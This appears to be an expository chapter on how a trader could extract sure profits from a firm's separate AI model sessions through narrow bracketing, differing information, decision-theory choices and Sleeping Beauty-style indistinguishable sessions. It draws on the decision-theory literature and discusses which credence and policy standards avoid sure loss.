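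| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | +240 | −760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | +250 | −750 |

The less popular combination offers the same probabilities as the popular one, but each outcome is 10 dollars better. Suppose one draw from an urn with one white ball and three black ones settles both gambles. White pays the risky gain, and black triggers the risky loss. The popular combination is then 10 dollars worse whichever ball comes out. If the gambles have separate draws, the popular combination may sometimes turn out better, but it still offers the same probabilities of amounts that are 10 dollars lower. Economists say the popular combination is first-order stochastically dominated, and nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose it.

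A trader can collect the 10 dollars from separate sessions. Suppose a firm owes a sure 750 dollars and holds a ticket for the risky gain, which pays 1,000 dollars if the ball is white. The trader buys the ticket from one session for 240 dollars, then takes over the 750-dollar debt from another session, which agrees to pay 1,000 dollars if the ball is black. The trader has spent 990 dollars and will receive 1,000 whichever ball is drawn. This can happen even if both sessions know that white has a 25% chance and both have transitive preferences.

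Narrow bracketing means applying one's preferences to each choice without regard to the others. It is one way of deciding separately, and Rabinowicz argued that a trader can exploit a competent agent only if the agent decides separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, worked out which attitudes to risk make narrow bracketing dangerous.

Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's expected value minus the sure amount the agent considers equally good. Suppose that adding the same sum to every payoff of some gamble changes the agent's premium by more than δ. Then there is a pair of independent choices, each between two options, in which a narrow bracketer picks a combination dominated by an amount δ.

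Tversky and Kahneman's pair shows why. The risky loss is the risky gain with 1,000 dollars subtracted from both payoffs. Someone who takes a sure 240 dollars over a gamble worth 250 on average has a premium of at least 10. Someone who takes the risky loss over a sure loss of 750, its expected value, has a premium of zero or less. A person who makes both choices therefore gives up money to avoid a risk in one and accepts the same risk without compensation in the other. Reversing both choices would leave the risk unchanged and save 10 dollars.

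Among agents who maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion escape. Their premium for a gamble stays the same however much is added to all its payoffs, which requires a utility function of the form

v(x) = α − β·e^(−rx),

or a straight line, which makes the agent risk neutral. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that economists widely agree that other functions fit people better. They also prove that an agent who mostly considers the total, and gives only a little weight to each choice in isolation, can still end up with a dominated combination.

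Constant absolute risk aversion protects an agent only when the gambles are independent. Suppose a firm holds two tickets, one paying 100 dollars if it rains tomorrow and the other paying 100 dollars if it doesn't. Two sessions each handle one ticket. Both put the chance of rain at 50% and are somewhat averse to risk, so each sells its ticket to a trader for 46 dollars. The trader pays 92 dollars for a pair of tickets that is certain to return 100. Each session gave a reasonable discount on a risky ticket, but the two tickets together carried no risk. When gambles can be correlated, only a risk-neutral narrow bracketer is safe.

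Rabin and Weizsäcker also tested how often people fall into this trap, both in a London laboratory and in a survey of Americans. Some participants saw the two choices separately, and others chose among the four combinations.

| Stakes and presentation | Chose the dominated combination |
|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes, two choices | 28% |
| Laboratory, small hypothetical stakes, two choices | 34% |
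| Laboratory, large hypothetical stakes, two choices | 54% |
| Laboratory, small real stakes, four combinations | 0% |
| Survey, large hypothetical stakes, two choices | 66% |
| Survey, large hypothetical stakes, four combinations | 6% |

Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that about 89% of the survey's decisions came from narrow bracketing, and that the typical respondent could be led to give up about 183 dollars in a single pair of choices. Skill at mathematics made little difference. In another of their examples, 29% of people chose the dominated combination even when they could see all four combinations, a result the researchers could not explain.

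These people could see both choices, usually on the same page. Moving the choices to separate screens, with other tasks in between, changed the results only slightly, so most of them were already behaving much like separate sessions. A combined presentation could still help them, as a single query containing all 14 questions had helped GPT-OSS-120B. A session that sees only one of the two choices cannot combine them, however carefully it reasons. A firm can check whether its own model is at risk by giving the two choices to different sessions and adding up the answers.

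### Sessions that know different things

Suppose two sessions see forecasts from rival weather services. The first session prices a one-dollar bet on rain at 0.60, and the second prices it at 0.40. The trader buys the bet from the second session and sells an identical bet to the first.

| Trader's bet | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Buys from the second session at 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Sells to the first session at 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
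| Total | +0.20 | +0.20 |

As in the earlier weather example, each session may be coherent on its own. Here each has also responded sensibly to the forecast it received.

In a 1991 paper, the philosopher David Christensen made the same point about a married couple. If a husband and wife share their finances but disagree about the chance of rain, a bookmaker can buy a bet on rain from the one who thinks it less likely and sell the same bet to the other at a higher price. The household then loses money whether or not it rains. This doesn't show that either spouse is irrational, because two rational people can disagree.

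Christensen argued against using Dutch books over time as tests of rationality. In the storm-warning example, the evening session priced rain lower than the morning session's conditional credence implied, and the trader profited from the gap. Any Dutch book of this kind becomes a Dutch book against a couple if a second person takes the place of the later self. So if the couple's loss doesn't show that anyone is irrational, an individual's loss over time doesn't show it either, unless there is some reason, apart from the lost money, why a person's earlier and later credences should fit together. A defender of conditionalization will say there is one, because a person who changes their mind ought to have learned something, whereas two spouses may never have agreed.

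A change in the stakes can have the same effect as a change in information. Some philosophers think that what a person knows depends on the stakes, so someone may know when the train leaves when betting one dollar but not when betting a thousand. *How to lose your memory without losing your money* (Bradley 2024) discusses a series of arguments that a trader can exploit people whose knowledge shifts in this way. Beddor, following Christensen, defends these people by comparing them to people who forget, whose losses to such a trader are no sign of irrationality.

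Brian Hedden defends a stronger position, time-slice rationality. He holds that what someone can rationally believe or do depends only on their state of mind at that moment. Their beliefs about what they thought yesterday, or will think tomorrow, matter in the same way as their beliefs about what other people think. His view therefore treats one person at two times like Christensen's couple. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because memories and plans seem to connect a person's life over time. But separate sessions don't have those memories or plans, so Hedden's view describes them much better than people.

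Spouses have different upbringings and may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same forecast, but two sessions of one model share their weights and standing instructions. If they see the same evidence, neither has any basis for disagreeing with the other. Their disagreement is like the couple's only if it comes from evidence that one has and the other lacks. If it comes from the wording of the question, the order of the options or a random draw, it is more like one person's self-contradiction. A firm can find out which it is by putting both sets of documents into both contexts and asking again. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, every session that priced a given stock had the same 60 returns, so the incoherence they measured was like self-contradiction.

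### Three hats

Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a puzzle about three people who differ only in what they can see. The three start with the same credences, and all want the group to make money. A fair coin decides whether each of them gets a black or a white hat. Each can see the others' hats but not their own.

The trader offers bets on the claim that the hats are not all the same colour. Before anyone looks, the claim has a probability of 3/4, because six of the eight possible arrangements make it true. After they look, anyone who sees one black hat and one white hat knows the claim is true. Anyone who sees two matching hats gives it a probability of 1/2, because it depends on the colour of their own hat. At least one person sees two matching hats, however the coins fell.

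Before the group members look, the trader sells the group a bet that pays 4 dollars if the claim is true, for the fair price of 3 dollars. After they look, the trader offers to buy an identical bet from each person in turn for 2 dollars, and stops when someone accepts.

| Group's result | Hats all the same | Hats not all the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bet bought for 3 dollars | −3 | +1 |
| Bet sold for 2 dollars | +2 | −2 |
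| Total | −1 | −1 |

The trader doesn't need to see any of the hats. The same trick would work on three sessions if each had two of three test results in its context.

However, Bovens and Rabinowicz concluded that this Dutch book fails against people who think strategically about each other's answers. Suppose that the trader asks people in a random order. If the claim is true, only one person sees two matching hats, and the trader is certain to reach that person because the others refuse. If the claim is false, all three see matching hats and would accept, so each of them has only a 1/3 chance of being the one the trader asks. For someone who sees two matching hats, receiving the offer is therefore evidence that the claim is true. It raises the probability from 1/2 to

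(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

This person should ask for 3 dollars instead of 2, and at that price the trader makes nothing.

The same reasoning applies to the rival weather forecasts. Suppose that all the sessions start from the same coherent credences, update them correctly on their own contexts and value bets at their expected value, and that the trader's offer to each session depends only on that session's own answers. Each trade a session accepts then has an expected value of at least zero, judged by the shared starting credences. So does the sum of the trades, which means they can't lose money in every possible case. To guarantee a profit, the trader has to look at what one session answered before deciding what to offer another.

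A trader who keeps records does that. A session could protect itself by treating each offer as evidence about what other sessions have said, as the person in the hat should, but only if it knew how the trader chooses the offers. A session that considers each offer purely on its merits will sell for 2 dollars.

### Sessions that have to guess each other's choices

Sometimes a session lacks information about what another session will do. Whether this exposes the firm to losses depends partly on how the session reasons about choices that it can't influence but that are likely to resemble its own.

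An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the act with the best expected effects. It treats everything the act can't affect as fixed, even things the act is evidence about. A session told to "take the other sessions' orders as given" would reason this way about those orders. Under the main rival, evidential decision theory, an agent judges each act by the results it should expect on learning that it had chosen that act.

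*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer on which the two theories recommend different choices. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Under causal decision theory, buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.50 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars, so the buyer buys a box. But whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing money, so the buyer loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 dollars on average.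 An evidential decision theorist would buy nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a sure one by adding an earlier choice. On Monday, the buyer can pay 20 cents to avoid receiving the offer on Tuesday. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so the buyer pays, losing 20 cents for certain when refusing both offers would have cost nothing. They also consider a version in which the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs and decision theory, and she still pays. Two sessions of one model could easily be in the same position.

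The seller can profit even if she predicts correctly only 55% of the time, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal decision theorist still expects a profit of at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, and the seller makes about 5 cents per sale on average. A trader could probably predict a session at least this well by showing the same offer to fresh sessions beforehand.

This gives the seller knowledge the buyer lacks, which usually disqualifies a Dutch book. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the problem by having someone else predict the choice and fill the boxes, so the seller never knows what is inside.

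A buyer that chose by an unpredictable coin toss would defeat the scheme, and the randomness in a language model's answers might too. But causal decision theory never gives the buyer a reason to prefer tossing the coin to picking a box, and at best leaves it indifferent. The seller can also discourage randomising by emptying the boxes if she sees the buyer do it.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that a better version of causal decision theory doesn't recommend buying a box. He thinks an agent should choose an act only if it looks best at the moment of choice, once the agent has taken into account what its own leanings reveal. As soon as the buyer leans towards box 1, it should expect the money to be in box 2, and vice versa, so it should stay undecided. The buyer makes a profit on average if the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, but no choice is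 stable if she can. Schwarz accepts that a buyer who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday might sensibly pay 20 cents on Monday.

He is more troubled by a case from Gallow. An agent takes one of three boxes arranged in a circle and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box around the circle. A predictor has already guessed which box the agent will end up with. The predicted box contains nothing, the box after it contains $100, and the box before it contains a $100 debt.

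Suppose the agent holds box 1. If the predictor expected it to swap, box 1 contains the debt and box 2 is empty. If the predictor expected it to keep box 1, box 1 is empty and box 2 contains 100 dollars. Either way, box 2 is worth 100 dollars more than box 1, so a causal decision theorist pays the 60 dollars to swap. If the predictor never errs, this agent is certain to end up with an empty box and lose the 60 dollars, while an agent that kept its first box would have broken even.

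According to Schwarz, Gallow compares the stages of a person's life to separate agents in a tragedy of the commons, where individually sensible choices ruin a shared resource. Schwarz objects that a tragedy of the commons requires conflicting aims and can't happen among agents who care only about the total. Sessions usually do care only about the total, since they all trade for the same principal. But agents with the same aim can still lose money by guessing wrongly about one another.

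*Dutch-Booking CDT* describes another way to exploit causal decision theorists, using one bet placed together with the act and another immediately afterwards. Suppose that in the seller's original offer, a session thinks box 1 has a 50% chance of containing money. It buys the box, along with a 50-cent ticket that pays 1 dollar if the box is full. The next session sees the purchase in its context, so it puts the chance at only 25% and sells the ticket for 25 cents. The firm loses 25 cents on the ticket whatever the box contains. A person might foresee the second sale and refuse the first ticket, but a session that doesn't know about the later offer can't.

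### Copies without a predictor

One participant in an online discussion of these cases suggested replacing the predictor with several very similar agents and exploiting their inability to coordinate. A comment on *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* describes such a game. Each agent answers "Sensible" or "Exceptional", and "Sensible" earns 1 dollar. Everyone who gave the more common answer then loses 2 dollars, and everyone who gave the less common answer gains 2.

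An agent that expects most of the others to answer "Sensible" should answer "Exceptional", which earns 2 dollars instead of losing 1. But similar agents will make similar guesses. If they all expect "Sensible", they all answer "Exceptional" and each loses 2 dollars. If they all expect "Exceptional", they all answer "Sensible" and each loses 1 dollar. A firm that ran 100 sessions would lose 200 or 100 dollars. If each session had chosen its answer by tossing a coin, the firm would have made money on average.

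Having each session maximize the firm's total instead of its own score would hardly help, because one answer out of 100 rarely changes which side is larger. The sessions fail because each treats the others' answers as fixed, even though the same reasoning determines all their answers, including its own.

Two sessions are enough for a joint loss. Suppose a trader offers each session a choice of two boxes at 1 dollar each, and puts 3 dollars in the box a session chooses unless the other session chooses the same one. Each session reasons like Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer and concludes that at least one box is worth buying. If their contexts are identical and their answers involve no randomness, they choose the same box, and the firm pays 2 dollars for nothing. The trader needs to be confident that the sessions will match, because the firm would make 4 dollars if they chose different boxes.

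### When a group is free from arbitrage

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, extended de Finetti's theorem from one person's bets to the choices of a group. They assume that payoffs are in money and known to everyone, and that the players are risk neutral. They treat a player who chooses one option over another as accepting a small bet on that choice. The player wins the difference in payoff if the chosen option turns out better, and loses it if the rejected one would have been better. An outside trader sets the size of these bets before anyone plays.

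An outcome of the game is jointly coherent if the trader has no set of bets that wins in that outcome and never loses in any other. Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a way of recommending an action to each player, possibly at random, so that nobody gains by ignoring their recommendation if the others follow theirs. Traffic lights are an example, because a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to have a red light and so does best by going.

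One of their examples can be retold with two sessions. A purchasing session orders fast or slow delivery, and a sales session promises customers an early or late date. The firm credits each session with its own department's profit. The table lists purchasing's profit first.

| | Sales promises early | Sales promises late |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing orders fast | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Purchasing orders slow | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

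Purchasing always earns a dollar more from fast delivery, so sales should promise an early date. But suppose sales expects slow delivery and promises a late date. That promise is reasonable given its beliefs, and its credences may be coherent.

If sales promises late delivery, it accepts a bet that pays it 1 dollar if delivery is slow and costs it 1 dollar if delivery is fast. If purchasing orders slow delivery, it accepts a bet that costs it 1 dollar whatever sales does. The trader takes one unit of the bet with sales and two of the bet with purchasing.

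| Trader's profit | Sales promises early | Sales promises late |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing orders fast | 0 | 1 |
| Purchasing orders slow | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The trader breaks even if the purchasing session orders fast and the sales session promises early, and profits otherwise. That pair of choices is the game's only correlated equilibrium. If purchasing orders fast and sales promises late, each session can justify its own choice, but the trader takes a dollar from the two together.

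Nau and McCardle also describe a game in which each player has three options and the trader wins unless both players choose the middle one. The other options make sense only for a player that believes it can outguess an opponent who is trying to outguess it. A session playing against a copy of itself has especially little reason to believe this.

To avoid arbitrage altogether, the players have to act as though their beliefs about each other came from a shared prior. Nau's *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* shows that when players are risk-averse, this condition applies instead to each outcome's probability multiplied by how much the player values an extra dollar in that outcome. Two sessions may agree on the chance of a flood and still price flood insurance differently if one session's department would need the money much more than the other's.

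Joint coherence is a weak standard for a firm's sessions. Suppose two sessions each choose between an old payment system and a new one. The firm earns 2 dollars if both choose the old system, 4 dollars if both choose the new one, and nothing if they differ. If both choose the old system, neither session can raise the firm's earnings by switching alone, so the outcome is jointly coherent even though the firm earns half of what it could. Even choosing different systems is jointly coherent, because it can happen in an equilibrium where both sessions choose at random.

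Nau and McCardle's theorem also doesn't cover a trader who can predict the sessions, because it assumes the trader knows only the payoffs. In the game with the two 1-dollar boxes, choosing the same box is jointly coherent, since sessions that picked by tossing separate coins would sometimes match. But a trader who has tested the model knows that its sessions always match, and collects 2 dollars each time.

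Sessions with identical contexts can choose different boxes only if their answers involve some randomness. But if each context includes a session number, the standing instructions can assign box 1 to odd numbers and box 2 to even numbers. That is a correlated equilibrium, because a session that expects the other to follow its number has no reason to ignore its own. An odd-numbered and an even-numbered session would then make 4 dollars for the firm, at the trader's expense.

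## Forgetting, and not knowing which session this is

Assigning boxes by session number works only if each session can see its number. If the firm leaves the numbers out, both sessions receive the same text and neither can tell which one it is. Each session then has to form a belief about its place in the sequence, and a trader can sometimes profit from that belief.

### Decision points that look the same

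Game theorists group the decision points that an agent can't tell apart into an information set. An agent can tell sessions apart only by their contexts, so two sessions with identical contexts belong to the same information set, even if one runs on Monday and the other on Friday, or one is a trader's rehearsal and the other is the real offer. A policy can't prescribe accepting an offer in one of these sessions and refusing it in the other, but it can prescribe accepting with 30% probability, with a separate random draw in each session.

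An agent has perfect recall if, at every decision point, it still knows everything it saw and did earlier, and imperfect recall otherwise. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call an agent absentminded if it can pass through the same information set twice in one course of events. A session that can see that the firm now holds contract B, but not what the firm held before, has imperfect recall. If the trader repeats yesterday's offer word for word and nothing else in the context has changed, the agent is absentminded too.

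People forget in irregular ways, so this model describes them rather poorly, but it fits organisations better. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a 1957 interpretation by John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share its interests and follow simple instructions at different times. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues add the case of one AI agent that users run many times in different places. Its designers know exactly what each copy will remember.

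### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver has to take the second exit from the highway to get home. Getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he has to sleep at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can't plan to get home for certain, because he would need one answer at the first exit and a different answer at the second. But suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

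4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25, still more than either fixed policy. Isbell proved that randomising can beat every fixed policy only if the agent is absentminded. Two sessions with the same prompt are in the driver's position if the firm needs them to do different things.

The example became famous as a paradox. Suppose the driver can't randomise, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, while his plan is worth only 1. He wants to abandon the best plan, although he has learned nothing and his preferences haven't changed.

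Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so on reaching an exit he should give a probability of 0.6 to its being the first. If he could now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, he would expect

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3.

The conflict disappears if he considers changing only his present answer and assumes that he follows the plan at the other exit. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the best plan passes this test in general. The test also fits the position of a session, which can choose its own answer but can't rewrite the policy for the others.

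### Sleeping Beauty and her bets

The driver used a probability of 0.6 without much argument. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000, the probability is in dispute. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of the first waking. All the wakings look the same to her. How probable should she think heads is when she wakes?

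Halfers say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing. Thirders say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Sessions face the same problem whenever the number of sessions depends on the outcome they are betting on. For example, a firm might start a session for every news alert it receives about a merger. If the merger fails, there will be one alert, and if it succeeds, there will be two with identical wording. A session that has just received an alert is in Beauty's position.

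In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers. The trader offers Beauty a $15 bet on tails on Sunday and a $10 bet on heads at every waking, all at even odds. A halfer considers all these bets fair.

| Beauty's result | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet on tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday bet on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday bet on heads | No waking | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

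A trader who is still making offers on Tuesday knows that the coin landed tails. This isn't an unfair advantage, because the trader settles the terms before the toss and offers the same bet at every waking.

Let t be the Sunday stake and s the stake at each waking. The halfer's total is s − t after heads and t − 2s after tails. The halfer therefore loses either way if t is between s and 2s, as with s = 10 and t = 15.

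A thirder refuses the waking bet, since she expects to lose 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 10 dollars, or about 3.33. She considers a bet that loses s after tails fair only if it wins 2s after heads. Together with the Sunday bet, such a bet leaves her with 2s − t after heads and t − 2s after tails. These totals add up to zero, so they can't both be losses, whatever the stakes and whichever side of the bets she takes. With the same stakes as before, she gains 5 dollars after heads and loses 5 after tails.

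### Whether one answer counts once or twice

Hitchcock's Dutch book assumes that Beauty considers only the bet in front of her, as a causal decision theorist would. An evidential decision theorist takes her answer as evidence of what she does at every identical waking. If she accepts, she expects to win 10 dollars after heads and lose 20 after tails. Even with a credence of 1/2 in heads, she expects accepting to lose her 5 dollars, so she refuses. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, credits this reply to Draper and Pust, who built on earlier work by Arntzenius.

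Thirders who reason evidentially have the opposite problem, because they count the second waking twice. Suppose each waking bet wins $1 after tails and loses $3 after heads. An evidential thirder expects 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, a gain of about 33 cents, so she accepts at every waking. The trader also has her bet $2.50 on heads at even odds on Sunday, and she loses 50 cents whichever way the coin lands.

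| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 1/2 in heads | Sure loss possible | Safe |
| Credence 1/3 in heads | Safe | Sure loss possible |

Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that the two safe combinations are immune to Dutch books in this problem and in many variants of it. Conitzer points out that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers by arguing that Hitchcock's Dutch book works only against halfers who accept causal decision theory, and that this theory is unsuitable for the problem.

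Some halfers are still vulnerable if the trader tells Beauty which day it is. On waking, such a halfer assigns probability 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3. The trader could buy from her on Sunday, for 50 cents, a bet that pays one dollar if the coin lands heads, and sell it back to her on Monday for 66 cents. Since she always wakes on Monday, she is certain to lose 16 cents. "Double halfers" avoid this loss by keeping their credence in heads at 1/2 even after learning the day.

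### Prompts that differ in a detail

Conitzer's own Dutch book works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders. In this variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty always wakes on both days. The first of two coin tosses decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and the second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour from Monday's.

Before the experiment, the trader sells her, for 20 dollars, a bet that pays 42 dollars if the second coin comes up "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the trader offers her, for 24 dollars, a bet that pays 33 dollars if the second coin comes up "opposite".

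| Beauty's result | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in Monday's room | −24 | +9 |
| Bet in Tuesday's room | Not offered | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in the white room. It is equally likely to be Monday with grey to follow, Monday with black to follow, or Tuesday after black, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. A causal decision theorist values the bet at 2/3 × 33 = 22 dollars and refuses to pay 24. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she accepts here, she would also accept in the black room, where the situation is parallel. She then has a 2/3 chance of gaining 18 dollars across the two rooms and a 1/3 chance of losing 24, for an average gain of 4 dollars. She therefore accepts, and she would accept in a black room for the same reason.

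Her mistake comes from a biased selection of cases. A bet in the black room loses money only if she wakes in black on Monday and in grey on Tuesday. She is now in the white room, so she knows this hasn't happened. She therefore counts the possible gains from accepting the bet in the black room and none of the losses.

The book works only if she treats her answer in one room as evidence about her answer in a different but equivalent room. Otherwise she would refuse. Sessions could easily meet this condition, because a model should usually give the same answer to two prompts that differ only in a ticket number. But this isn't guaranteed, since irrelevant notes changed GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities.

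### When thirder credences are enough

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015), a companion paper, proves a more general result for causal thirders. In what Conitzer calls additive games, a causal thirder who considers each waking by itself follows the ex ante best policy. A game is additive if the agent's answers never affect how many times it wakes or what it sees on waking, and its total payoff is the sum of a separate payoff for each answer.

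In the proof, the agent planning before the experiment weights the payoff at each possible waking by the probability of the coin result that leads to it. On waking, a thirder's credence in each of the wakings she can't tell apart is proportional to that same probability, so the answer that seems best to her then is also the best one to have planned. A halfer splits the probability of tails between two wakings, so she gives each of them too little weight.

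A trader therefore can't construct a Dutch book against a causal thirder if the thirder knows the scheme in advance, her answers don't affect later offers or the results of other bets, and wakings that look the same come with the same bet. The second condition excludes much of what a careful trader does. In the hosting pump, for example, the firm's answer to one offer determines which contract it holds when the next offer arrives.

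Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that these arguments involve fixed sums and assume that Beauty will accept any bet with a positive expected value. Someone who accepts every such bet and stakes their winnings on the next one could go bankrupt. If Beauty can stake any share of her wealth at even odds, she maximises her expected wealth by staking all of it on tails every time. After one experiment she has either eight times her money or nothing, and if she keeps repeating the experiment, she is sure to lose everything eventually.

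Abramowitz has her maximise long-run growth instead, which investors call the Kelly criterion. Suppose she stakes a share b of her wealth on tails at each waking and nothing on Sunday. Over one experiment that lands heads and another that lands tails, her wealth is multiplied by (1 − b)(1 + b)². This is highest at b = 1/3, which would turn 100 dollars into about 118.50. She gets the same answer whether she plans on Sunday with a probability of 1/2 or decides at each waking with a credence of 1/3 in heads.

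A trader can still exploit a halfer who bets this way. Suppose the Sunday bet doubles her wealth after tails and cuts it by 34% after heads, while each waking bet raises it by 50% after heads and cuts it by 33% after tails. A halfer expects each bet to make her wealth grow, since 2 × 0.66 and 1.5 × 0.67 are both more than 1. But 100 dollars becomes 99 after heads (100 × 0.66 × 1.5) and about 90 after tails (100 × 2 × 0.67²).

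A thirder refuses that waking bet, because she counts the tails result twice and 1.5 × 0.67² is only 0.67. Abramowitz proves that no such book works against her. Let H and T be the factors by which the Sunday bet multiplies her wealth after heads and tails, and let h and t be the factors for each waking bet. She accepts only if HT > 1 and ht² > 1, so HTht² > 1. A sure loss would require Hh < 1 and Tt² < 1, which would make the same product less than 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so this is in effect another additive game. The approach also suits sessions that can't see the firm's balance, because each stake is a share of the balance rather than a fixed amount.

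### Three standards for a policy

The results so far suggest three ways to judge a policy when sessions can't tell where they are.

| Standard | What the policy has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Ex ante best policy | No other policy has a higher expected value before any session starts |
| Evidential equilibrium, double-halfer credences | No gain from changing the answer throughout one information set |
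| Causal equilibrium, thirder credences | No gain from changing the answer once, with every other answer fixed |

In general, a thirder's credence in being at a particular decision point is the probability of reaching that point divided by the expected number of visits to the information set. A double halfer's credence in a complete course of events is its original probability divided by the probability of reaching the information set.

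Both equilibria can be restated in terms of the policy's value before any session starts. Tewolde and colleagues show that a policy is a causal equilibrium exactly when it meets the standard first-order conditions for maximizing this value, so very small changes bring no gain to a first approximation. It is an evidential equilibrium when no change confined to one information set, however large, raises this value. The best policy is therefore always an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one, but some evidential equilibria are not the best policy and some causal equilibria are not evidential.

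Conitzer's game Three Awakenings shows that a causal equilibrium can earn less than another policy. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives 200 dollars if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and 100 if she presses it all three times. Always pressing Right is a causal equilibrium, because pressing Left just once would reduce her payment from 100 dollars to nothing. Always pressing Left would earn 200 dollars, and pressing Right with a probability of about 15% each time would earn about 221 on average. An evidential decision theorist would abandon the policy of always pressing Right, because she expects that if she changes her choice at one waking, she will change it at all three.

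This remedy depends on identical prompts. In the earlier example, two sessions each choose between an old payment system and a new one. If both see the same text, an evidential reasoner moves from the old system to the new one. If one prompt comes from purchasing and the other from sales, the sessions are in different information sets, and changing the choice in one doesn't change it in the other. The firm earns nothing if the systems don't match, so both sessions stay with the old system. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a game of this form to show that either kind of equilibrium can be worse than the best policy by any factor, because there is no limit on how much the new system could be worth.

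### Why the best policy avoids sure loss

If the firm can refuse every offer for free, the ex ante best policy can't suffer a sure loss. Let U(π) be the firm's expected gain from a policy π before any session starts, and let R be the policy of refusing everything. Refusing costs nothing, so U(R) = 0. The best policy π* is at least as good as R, so

U(π*) ≥ U(R) = 0.

If π* lost money in every possible outcome, U(π*) would be an average of negative numbers and therefore negative, which contradicts this.

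Memory plays no part in the proof, so it applies however much the sessions forget and however many of them look alike. The firm's probabilities don't have to be accurate, because an average of losses is negative whatever the weights. But the proof does make some assumptions:

- Sessions can recognise an offer and refuse it at no cost.
- The firm has allowed for everything the trader might do. The trader may adapt to earlier answers, or even design the scheme after studying the policy, because refusing everything is worth zero in any case. But if the trader makes an offer that the firm considered impossible, the result may not be among the outcomes in the average.
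- A single probability distribution covers all the outcomes, including the agent's own random draws.
- The firm values final results consistently. For bets, it can simply count the money, and it can be averse to risk as long as it considers the total. The firm with cyclic preferences over hosting contracts has no such values, so it has no best policy in this sense.

A policy that meets these conditions may still lose on average if the firm's probabilities are wrong.

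In Hitchcock's case, the firm can avoid the loss without deciding whether halfers or thirders are right. Before the coin toss, a policy of accepting the waking bet has an expected value of 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 dollars, so the standing instructions should be to refuse it.

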